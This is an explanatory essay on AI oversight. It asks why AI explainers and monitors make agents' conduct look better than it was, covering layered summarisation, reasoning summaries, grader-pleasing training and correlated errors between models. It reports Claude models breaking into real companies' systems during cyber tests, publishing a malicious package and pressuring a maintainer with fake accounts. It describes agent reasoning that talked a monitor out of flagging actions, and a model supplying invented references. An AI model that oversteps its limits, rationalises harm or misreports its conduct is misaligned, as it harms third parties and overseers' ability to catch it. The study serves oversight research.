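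The most worrying result came when the researchers corrupted some of the examples by changing their word order, so that the examples contradicted one another. Opus often stopped stating a word order when the examples conflicted, but Sonnet kept stating one even when half of them were wrong. For the language described above, Sonnet repeated the wrong order it had given with clean examples and added only "but flexible". Opus told the reader to find the object by its prefix, which the corruption had not changed. A reader who sees only Sonnet's rule has almost no way to tell how poor the evidence for it was.

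The experiment has serious limits as a model of oversight. The summarisers were honest, and the researchers warn that the method does not help if a summariser is working against the overseer. The readers were small language models, whereas a person would have outside knowledge and could ask questions. The errors in the corrupted examples were random, but errors in real research tend to share a cause, which makes them look like a consistent finding.

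The scoring also works better for summaries of grammar than for summaries of misconduct. Leaving out a rule needed for one phrase in forty lowers the reader's score by at most 2.5 percentage points, but if one agent run in forty contains misconduct, a summary that leaves it out has failed at its main purpose. The summarisers could also pick out the facts useful for translation, because the reader's task was known in advance. An explainer often has to choose what to include before anyone knows what the overseer will need.

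### Summaries of summaries

Thousands of runs produce too many summaries to read, even short ones. The usual answer is to summarise the summaries, which is called layered or hierarchical summarisation. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used this method to look for misuse after it released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. The targets included click farms, which defraud advertisers with fake clicks on their ads. Any one click looks like ordinary software testing, so a monitor that scores interactions one at a time will miss the fraud.

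A model first summarizes a single interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary has a fixed structure covering the user's intent, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can then read many of them together, typically all those from one user. It writes a report on the pattern of use and the potential harms, cites representative interactions, and assigns a harm level that determines whether a person should review the case.

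The model has a list of harms to look for and an instruction to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. The instruction worked at least once, when the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-layer summaries with the original interactions. For judging harm, they rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough. These are good results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, but a summary could pass with minor flaws. A second-layer report draws on many summaries, so small error rates add up. At 4%, a report on 300 interactions would rest on about twelve summaries with major inaccuracies. Sumers and colleagues found the second-layer reports highly reliable in practice, but they give no comparable figure and acknowledge that the quality of such reports is harder to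 measure.

Losses build up from layer to layer. Suppose there are three layers, and each independently keeps a given detail with probability 0.9. The chance that the detail reaches the overseer is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%, so more than a quarter of details are lost on average.

That calculation treats the layers as independent, which they rarely are, because some details are easier to lose than others. For example, half the details might be striking, such as a deleted database, and each layer might keep those with probability 0.99, while the other half look routine and each layer keeps them with probability 0.81. The first layer still keeps 90% of all details, and 75% survive all three layers, slightly more than before. But 97% of the striking details survive, compared with only 53% of the routine-looking ones. If an agent has disguised its misconduct as routine work, the routine-looking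 details are the ones that matter, and nearly half of those are lost.

Using the same model at every layer could strengthen the dependence further. In the extreme case, the model would judge a detail the same way at every layer, so any detail that passed the first would pass the rest. Then 90% of details would survive, but the missing 10% would be of the same kind in every run, and more runs would not reveal them.

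The constant 0.9 may also be too high for the upper layers, which must fit more material into a limited space. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, fewer than a third of the details would reach the overseer.

Overseers are more likely to learn of conduct that is repeated. If the same conduct occurs in three runs, and each instance independently has a 73% chance of surviving the layers of summary, the chance that at least one survives is 98%. Layered summaries are therefore well suited to finding click farms, which repeat the same actions many times, but much less suited to finding a single password theft among thousands of runs.

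Layered summaries can pass on false details as easily as they lose true ones. If a first-layer summary of the database run falsely mentions a tested backup, the model at the next layer has no evidence against it. After processing fifty first-layer summaries, that model might report that the agents routinely test their backups, based on a single invented detail. The citations in Anthropic's second-layer reports guard against this, because a reviewer can open the cited interactions and compare them with the report.

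Reviewers read the second-layer report first, and went on to the cited interactions and a random sample of others only if they agreed that the report pointed to a possible violation. This would usually expose a report that wrongly indicated a violation, but it gave reviewers no reason to open the interactions behind a report that wrongly indicated none.

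## Why do explainers make an agent's conduct look better than it was?

Lost detail can't fully explain why the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation tended to favor the agents when judging misconduct.

An explainer's account could favour the agent for five reasons. The explainer may adopt the agent's point of view, or the agent's stated reasons may persuade it. A company may clean up the account by design before the overseer sees it. Training may have rewarded the explainer for accounts that people like. Or the explainer may deceive its overseer on purpose. The best evidence is about persuasion, because Anthropic has measured how an agent's reasoning changes a monitor's verdict.

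### Adopting the agent's point of view

An explainer may read thousands of lines in which the agent calls a stolen password "access" and a break-in "progress". If the explainer adopts those words, it settles questions that the overseer should decide. In the stolen-credentials case, for example, an analyst counted the approval of fellow attackers as permission.

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a simpler example of the problem. A model relied on a misleading hint in a question's metadata and said so openly in its chain of thought. The monitor read this but failed to flag it, labelling it a reasonable use of the information.

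Cases like these show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. They also don't show whether the explainer simply adopted the agent's framing or weighed its reasons and was persuaded. One way to test for persuasion is to remove the agent's reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. Anthropic did this after its models had broken into real companies.

### Anthropic's first account of its incidents

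After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

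In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down, looked for it online and broke into an unrelated company's system.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. To register, it needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number, so it tried to find money to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email provider and uploaded the package, which ran on 15 real systems. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into a security company's database.

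In July Anthropic explained the incidents mainly by a mistaken belief. Claude, which had been told that it had no internet access, thought the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It was open about the awkward details, reporting that Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, and had then persuaded itself that the internet it was using was not real. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it realised that its target was real.

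Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) withdrew much of that explanation. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. In its hurry to disclose the incidents, Anthropic had made the same mistake as an uncritical explainer. It concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed.

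The July search was also incomplete. The AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Among them was a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January, three months before the earliest incident in the July account.

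Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is far better evidence than the July search, but it still depends on whether the first scan flagged the right 2% of transcripts and whether Claude correctly judged the conduct of other Claude models.

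### Testing the agent's stated reasons

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by resampling. It cut the transcript off at a chosen action, edited what the model could see, had the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it still took the harmful step. In the longer continuations, another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses.

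At one point, the researchers cut the transcript at action 67 of roughly 1,880, as Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, and sampled continuations from there. With the original text, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of continuations. This rose to 88% when the researchers added signs of a real system, such as certificate details. But the added signs had no clear effect on what the model did. It acted outside its test environment in about 45% of continuations either way.

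When a line in the tool output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it. So its talk of a simulation was more than an excuse, and the model seems to have held on to the idea for as long as the evidence allowed.

Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only three outputs that way, about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. The same model therefore interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways, depending on what came before it. An explainer that reads a transcript from the beginning sees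 much of the same context, which could be why it comes to share the agent's view. Anthropic ran this comparison only on the agent, so it doesn't show how strongly the context would affect an explainer.

Asking the agent was no substitute for these experiments, because its answers depended on when and how it was asked. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the upload, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero by the time it published the package. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it took back the admission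 in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%.

The internal research model showed a milder version of the same bias. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a complete replica. It treated 31% of the evidence it gathered as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy of the model put the figure at 66%. Its decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, was unusual. When the researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. It might have stopped later in the other runs, but the original transcript made it look more careful than it was.

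The reason Opus 4.7 gave for its attack appears to have influenced its actions. It recognised that the company was real but said that the exercise authorised the attack. A registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference to how often the model acted against the company's site. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut that rate from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's belief that it was authorised was still careless, since it conceded every time that it had no permission once someone asked who had granted it.

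An explainer that repeated each agent's stated reason would have been roughly right about Opus 4.7 and badly wrong about Mythos 5. Careful reading could have raised suspicions about Mythos 5, but Anthropic needed to change the evidence to find out which reasons the models acted on. The method is imperfect because the edited transcripts already contained misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it, and because other models graded many of the results. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages.

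The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion after an incident in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas".

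In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked Mythos 5 and other models whether the maintainer was real, and counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid argument the investigators found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas confusion alone would have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

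The investigators also edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every run. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

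They also found that, across the models that attacked, only 11–57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the other runs, an explainer that searched the chain of thought for bad intentions would have found no admission to report, and might have concluded that the agent was innocent.

### How the reasoning persuaded a monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor was offline, meaning it reads transcripts after the fact. It consisted of Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to look mainly for sabotage, followed by a filter.

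The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in its chain of thought, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the prompts, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions, so the agent's reasoning must have made the difference. This is the clearest evidence that an agent's stated reasons can make its conduct look better to another model.

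Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem. The monitor caught the Opus 4.7 incident, flagging about half of the model's actions during the attack. It also caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model had identified the harm in its chain of thought, since none of the commands or results in the transcript triggered a flag. Without the chain of thought, the monitor would have caught Mythos 5 but missed the internal model.

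The live monitors that Anthropic built in August did better, reliably catching all these behaviours. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they look for an agent that is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When they detect this, they block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. They probably did better partly because they check for something narrower. Whether a command reaches the internet does not depend on what the agent believes about it. But Anthropic designed these monitors in response to the incidents, so catching these behaviours did not test them on unfamiliar cases.

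The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic had not built for this kind of failure, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. The internal model's run looked much like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier had instructions not to block intended capture-the-flag activity.

These were all tests of monitors, and Anthropic did not test written explanations. An explainer persuaded in the same way would write something like "the agent published a test package in a simulated environment", and the overseer would mistake this for a finding. The comparison with and without reasoning concerns a single Mythos 5 transcript, so it is strong evidence that reasoning can persuade a monitor in that case, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

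A model can accept a convincing but incorrect explanation even when it has been given the right answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It rated only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and it rated analyses "partially correct" more than twice as often as human judges did.

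In one case, a model claimed that a program would set aside too little memory because of a character marking the end of a piece of text. The explanation sounded expert, and the jury accepted it unanimously. But the function that measured the text and the functions that copied it all stopped at that character, so nothing could overflow. Two human reviewers rejected the analysis.

### Reasoning summaries

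Some accounts are cleaned up before the overseer sees them, such as the reasoning summaries that Anthropic shows in place of Claude's chain of thought. OpenAI also shows users only summaries of its reasoning models' chains of thought, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as an explicit safety decision.

One reason for this policy is to keep the raw reasoning honest. OpenAI found that if it penalised a model for "bad thoughts" in its chain of thought, the model could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. The company therefore avoids training the chain of thought to look acceptable. As a result, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns, the reasoning of these two openly available models can contain made-up content and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies. The card tells developers to filter, moderate or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users.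 Companies also have a commercial motive, because competitors can use raw reasoning to train their own models.

A summary lets a company show users something presentable without changing the model's original reasoning. That is reasonable for a user who wants help with an essay, but an overseer may need the parts that were left out. Li and colleagues argue that a summary may drop a model's hedges, changes of direction and corrections of its own mistakes, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure how often this happens.

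The Mythos 5 transcript shows what a summary could leave out. At action 81 the model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning it questioned whether the environment was real, wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, and then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. A summary might say that the model considered whether its environment was real and concluded that it was simulated. That would be accurate but would omit the clearest sign that the model knew what it was risking. Anthropic's and AISI's investigators worked from the full reasoning, and a customer with only summaries could not have repeated much of their analysis.

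There is little direct evidence on how faithful the summaries are. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares some of Claude's summaries with the hidden reasoning, which is about five times as long. One summary covered only the final part of the reasoning, about how to format the answer, and left out all the mathematics. The model that writes the summary is typically cheaper and less capable than the one that did the reasoning.

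In 9 of 18 reasoning traces from Claude Opus, the model stated its answer before deriving it. This order helps show whether the model worked the answer out or justified one it already had, and a summary that tidied up the order would hide that. However, the traces came from a small number of programming and mathematics problems, not from transcripts of misconduct. Companies do rewrite reasoning before they show it, but how much this makes bad conduct look better is still unknown.

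### Training for approval

Models learn how to report their work partly from the people or other models that grade their answers. If graders prefer fluent and reassuring accounts, training will produce more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that training a model on human approval could make its wrong answers more convincing without making it better at the task.

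In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned to tailor its output to please its graders. It addressed notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when the task hadn't mentioned one. It also added excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. An explainer with the same habit could mention every serious problem and still mislead, because the overseer would have to find the one important caveat among twenty trivial ones.

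People's preferences also influenced which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. The company trained one version on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The second version's training left out these tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, and now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a model trained with more such tasks scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

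These cases show that graders' and users' preferences can lead models to behave in unwanted ways, but they don't prove that training caused Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Anthropic found mild forms of it in 3.4% of that model's early training episodes and 2.0% of late ones. If training had been rewarding the behaviour directly, the rate should have risen. The company could not identify a single cause. None of this work measured whether training makes an explainer lenient towards other agents, so the claim that it does remains a plausible inference.

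An explainer trained on overseers' ratings would be more likely to make an agent's conduct look better than it was. When a report raises a false alarm, an overseer who checks the transcript finds the mistake and gives the report a lower rating. A report that misses a real problem usually goes unchecked and keeps its good rating. Over many ratings, the explainer would learn that reporting a problem is more likely to lower its rating than reporting that all is well.

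Even expert reviewers can give misleading feedback. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer. A monitor trained on those verdicts would have learned not to report real problems.

### Deliberate deception

An explainer deceives on purpose if it recognises misconduct and conceals it, perhaps to protect another copy of itself or because it shares the agent's goal. Its report could be identical to one from an explainer that the agent had merely persuaded, so investigators need evidence of what the explainer knew. Sometimes a model's written reasoning contains that evidence. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which a user asked OpenAI's o1-preview for references. The model reasoned that it could not verify any and ought to say so, then supplied references that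 appear to be invented. OpenAI classed such cases as intentional. The evidence on Mythos 5 is less clear. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, although tools that translate its internal activations into words sometimes indicated "this is real" while it was writing about a simulation. Those tools can produce false output, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive. Both cases concern models describing their own work, and Wijk and colleagues had no specific evidence that their analysts misled them on purpose, so overseers have to allow for deliberate deception by explainers without knowing how likely it is.

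### When a charitable reading is correct

Much odd-looking conduct is innocent, and an explainer that says so is working as intended. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the agent is assigned to break into a machine. Anthropic pointed out in July that such exercises often include realistic details, so a target that looks real may well be part of the test. Even an agent's claim that it is in a simulation is often true. During its training, Mythos 5 sometimes excused reckless acts on websites by saying, correctly, that the sites were fake.

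An account can also be too harsh. In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run, and it also broke into another party's machine. A report that mentioned only the break-in would be accurate but unfair, and Anthropic is less worried about this incident largely because the model tried to stop. Anthropic's own September account at first wrongly said that the internal research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems. A correction the next day reduced the number to one.

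Telling a model to be stricter can replace one kind of error with another. When Li and colleagues required their jury to quote code as evidence for every condition of a claimed security flaw, it stopped accepting bad analyses but rated almost none as correct, even though "correct" was the most common human verdict for all three models. An explainer that treated every agent's justification as an excuse would be about as useless as one that accepted them all, because the overseer would soon learn to ignore it.

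A charitable explanation is safest when it rests on evidence other than the agent's word. Opus 4.6's attempts to abandon its task are recorded as commands in the log, which anyone can check. In the Mythos 5 case, the idea that PyPI was simulated was the agent's own interpretation. When fresh copies of the same model read the tool outputs one at a time, they took most of them as evidence that PyPI was real. An explainer could fairly report that Mythos 5 described PyPI as simulated, as long as it also reported that evidence.

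## Do the explainer and the agent make the same mistakes?

An explainer can miss an agent's error even if the agent's reasoning hasn't misled it, because it may be prone to the same error. An explainer therefore helps catch errors only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the agent's.

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10% of its runs and the explainer misses 20% of errors. In 1,000 runs, the agent makes 100 errors and the explainer misses 20 of them, so 2% of all runs are wrong and unreported. But the developer may have measured that 20% miss rate on errors by many different agents. If the explainer tends to make the same mistakes as this agent and misses 50% of its errors, the overseer won't be told about 50 errors, or 5% of runs, even though the agent's error rate and the explainer's test score are the same as before.

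The title of *Catching One in Five* (2026) suggests that AI judges of transaction agents in real use can miss far more than 20%.

It doesn't take much overlap to get from 2% to 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for how often two models err together:

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the agent misjudges whether a command is safe in 10% of runs, and the explainer does so in 20%. The chance that both are wrong is then 0.02 + 0.12ρ, which reaches 5% when ρ is 0.25. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the text answers of 15 openly available models, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes" too often. Those models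 all judged the same fixed claims, so the figure may differ for agent runs.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Counting how often two models agree is not enough to show whether they make the same mistakes, because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Two models whose mistakes are unrelated will both be right on 81% of questions if each is right 90% of the time, but on only 25% if each is right half the time.

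Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For observed agreement, they take each multiple-choice question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, add up the results for all the options, and average over the questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show, either by both choosing the right option or by happening to choose the same wrong one:

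chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(n − 1)

In this formula, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options per question. A CAPA of 0 means the models are no more alike than their accuracy predicts. The maximum is 1, and a negative value means they disagree more than unrelated models would.

Suppose two models answer four-option questions with full confidence and choose the same option 85% of the time. If each is 90% accurate, chance agreement is 81.3% and CAPA is 0.20. If each is 50% accurate, chance agreement is 33.3% and CAPA is 0.78. An older measure, error consistency, also corrects for accuracy, but it counts two different wrong answers as agreement and doesn't account for how confident the models were.

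Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favour models like themselves. They gave models 8,707 exam questions in two forms, multiple choice and open-ended. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure the models' accuracy and similarity. Nine models then judged the open-ended answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher marks were partly justified, because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all nine remained statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice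 version and Llama had scored 51%.

The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. On both sets of questions, CAPA rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the rise, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, AI readers will become more likely to share agents' errors just as those errors become too subtle for people to catch.

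When a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels, it also improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. All of these results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the problem, researchers would need a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues know of none.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by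 chance.

The 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a miss rate. An overseer needs the miss rate, which is how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. Two models could both fail on 1% of questions or on 20%, and in either case they could give the same wrong answer on 60% of those shared failures.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder one. With those correlations, the agent in the example would make an error that the explainer doesn't report in 7.5% and 6.6% of runs, respectively.

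That calculation goes beyond the evidence, though. These studies tested models on answering questions and judging other models' answers, not on describing an agent's run. An explainer has an advantage over a model answering questions, because the transcript often shows what went wrong. If a backup tool returns "Disk full", the explainer can report the failure even if it would have made the same mistake as the agent. Shared blind spots probably matter most for errors that leave no such evidence, such as a wrong belief about what a command does, or a flawed method like using one fruit fly to represent a whole group.

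### Models judging their own work and their relatives'

When METR investigated an attack, it had to rely on copies of a model that had taken part in it, and many developers build monitors from their own models. A model that reviews its own actions might have the same misconceptions as before, but it could also just be too lenient.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models judged an action more leniently when it appeared to be their own. The models rated the same action when a user presented it for review in a fresh conversation, straight after producing it, or in response to a follow-up question. In one coding test, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure change when it appeared as their own earlier work. In a simulated office, a Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of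 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them.

The bias also made the ratings less informative. Ratings from fresh conversations scored 0.99 at separating working code from broken code, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in a single response. Letting models reason more did not reliably help.

Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The problem arose when the action appeared in the conversation as the model's own turn. The researchers' forum post, also called *Self-Attribution Bias*, reports that models in fresh conversations were hardly more lenient towards their own code than towards other models' code. An explainer that starts a new conversation should therefore avoid most of this bias, even if it is the same model as the agent. Self-reports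 and progress updates don't avoid it, because the agent writes them during its own run. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on examples that another model wrote could also miss the bias, since it often disappears there.

Models can also favour other models in their family, meaning those from the same developer. This bias is hard to measure because the family's answers may in fact be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how the same model's answers fared with a judge from its own family and with judges from three other families. In 9,312 comparisons between chat answers, a model's support was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher from its own family's judge. Familiar wording may explain much of the difference. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and when the researchers accounted for that, the estimated effect shrank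 by 61%. The four families studied are older and openly available.

Newer models show similar preferences when they judge agents. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave agents higher scores on a 7-point scale than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents. The two judges still ranked the agents in almost the same order. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which tested agents that handle customer complaints, found that each of the four judges favoured its own model family most, though GPT-5's preference was much weaker than the others'.

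But a judge from the agent's own model family can also be stricter than judges from other developers. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which describes an agent that maintains documentation, compared one such judge with a panel of three from other developers. The related judge marked 164 of 1,121 statements as incorrect, while the panel marked only 57. It also marked more as correct, 279 against 245, because it called fewer statements unverifiable.

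Family preference therefore seems common but not universal. A preference of three-quarters of a point on a 7-point scale would probably not lead an explainer to describe a break-in as routine work, though it could affect the wording of a borderline case. Preference is also a separate problem from shared error, since a judge that favors its own family may still notice every mistake, and even an impartial judge will miss whatever it doesn't understand.

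### Using another developer's model

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats building monitors that fail independently of the agent as a key unsolved problem. Having one company's model explain another company's agents solves only part of it. This removes family preference and makes deliberate collusion less likely, but does much less to reduce shared mistakes. On Chen's mix of standard tests, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. On the harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

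Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations instead of its written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula for joint errors shows why the gain is so small. In the example of the agent and the explainer, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of runs that are wrong and unreported from 6.3% to 5.1%. If the new explainer also had an error rate of 25% instead of 20%, most of that benefit would be lost, and the share would be 5.9%.

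*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, from an experiment closer to what an explainer does. Qwen2.5-72B answered questions that contained a misleading cue, such as a remark that experts recommended a particular option. A second model then read its reasoning and gave the final answer. When the cue was a false appeal to experts, Qwen2.5-72B alone was right 66.5% of the time. Accuracy was 74.0% when the second model was also from the Qwen family, and 82.8% when it was GPT-4o.

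However, the choice of outside model mattered a lot. On its own, Kimi-K2.5 resisted most of the cues very well, and it was right 87.5% of the time when given a false claim about what the majority had chosen. Its accuracy on that cue fell to 40.0% when it read Qwen's reasoning before answering. GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the four kinds of cue, but on the fourth, a user's stated opinion, it did slightly worse than no auditor. A company that picks an explainer for its performance on ordinary tests could therefore choose one that too readily accepts the agent's reasoning.

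A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some also train on other models' output. Even a different kind of system may make the same mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares language-model judges with what it calls typed decision models. When the researchers reworded prompts in ways that shouldn't have mattered, both kinds of judge changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts.

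An outside explainer may also have less evidence to work from, because of limits on sharing transcripts and raw reasoning. A company may therefore have to choose between an explainer with more independent judgement and one with better evidence.

### Using a weaker model

A weaker explainer is cheaper and probably less able to carry out a subtle deception. It will make more mistakes, but the results of Goel and colleagues suggest that these will be less like the mistakes of a capable agent.

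Suppose a company replaces an explainer that errs in 20% of runs with a weaker one that errs in 40%, and the correlation with the agent's errors drops from 0.25 to 0.1. The share of runs in which the agent errs and the explainer fails to report it rises from 5% to about 5.5%. The weaker explainer would do slightly better than the stronger one only if its mistakes were almost entirely unrelated to the agent's. It would probably also raise more false alarms.

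A weak explainer can raise false alarms because it cannot recognise good work. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. If a judge's own answer is wrong, it will mark the right one as a mistake. An overseer could therefore regularly receive complaints about sound work when the agent is more capable than the explainer.

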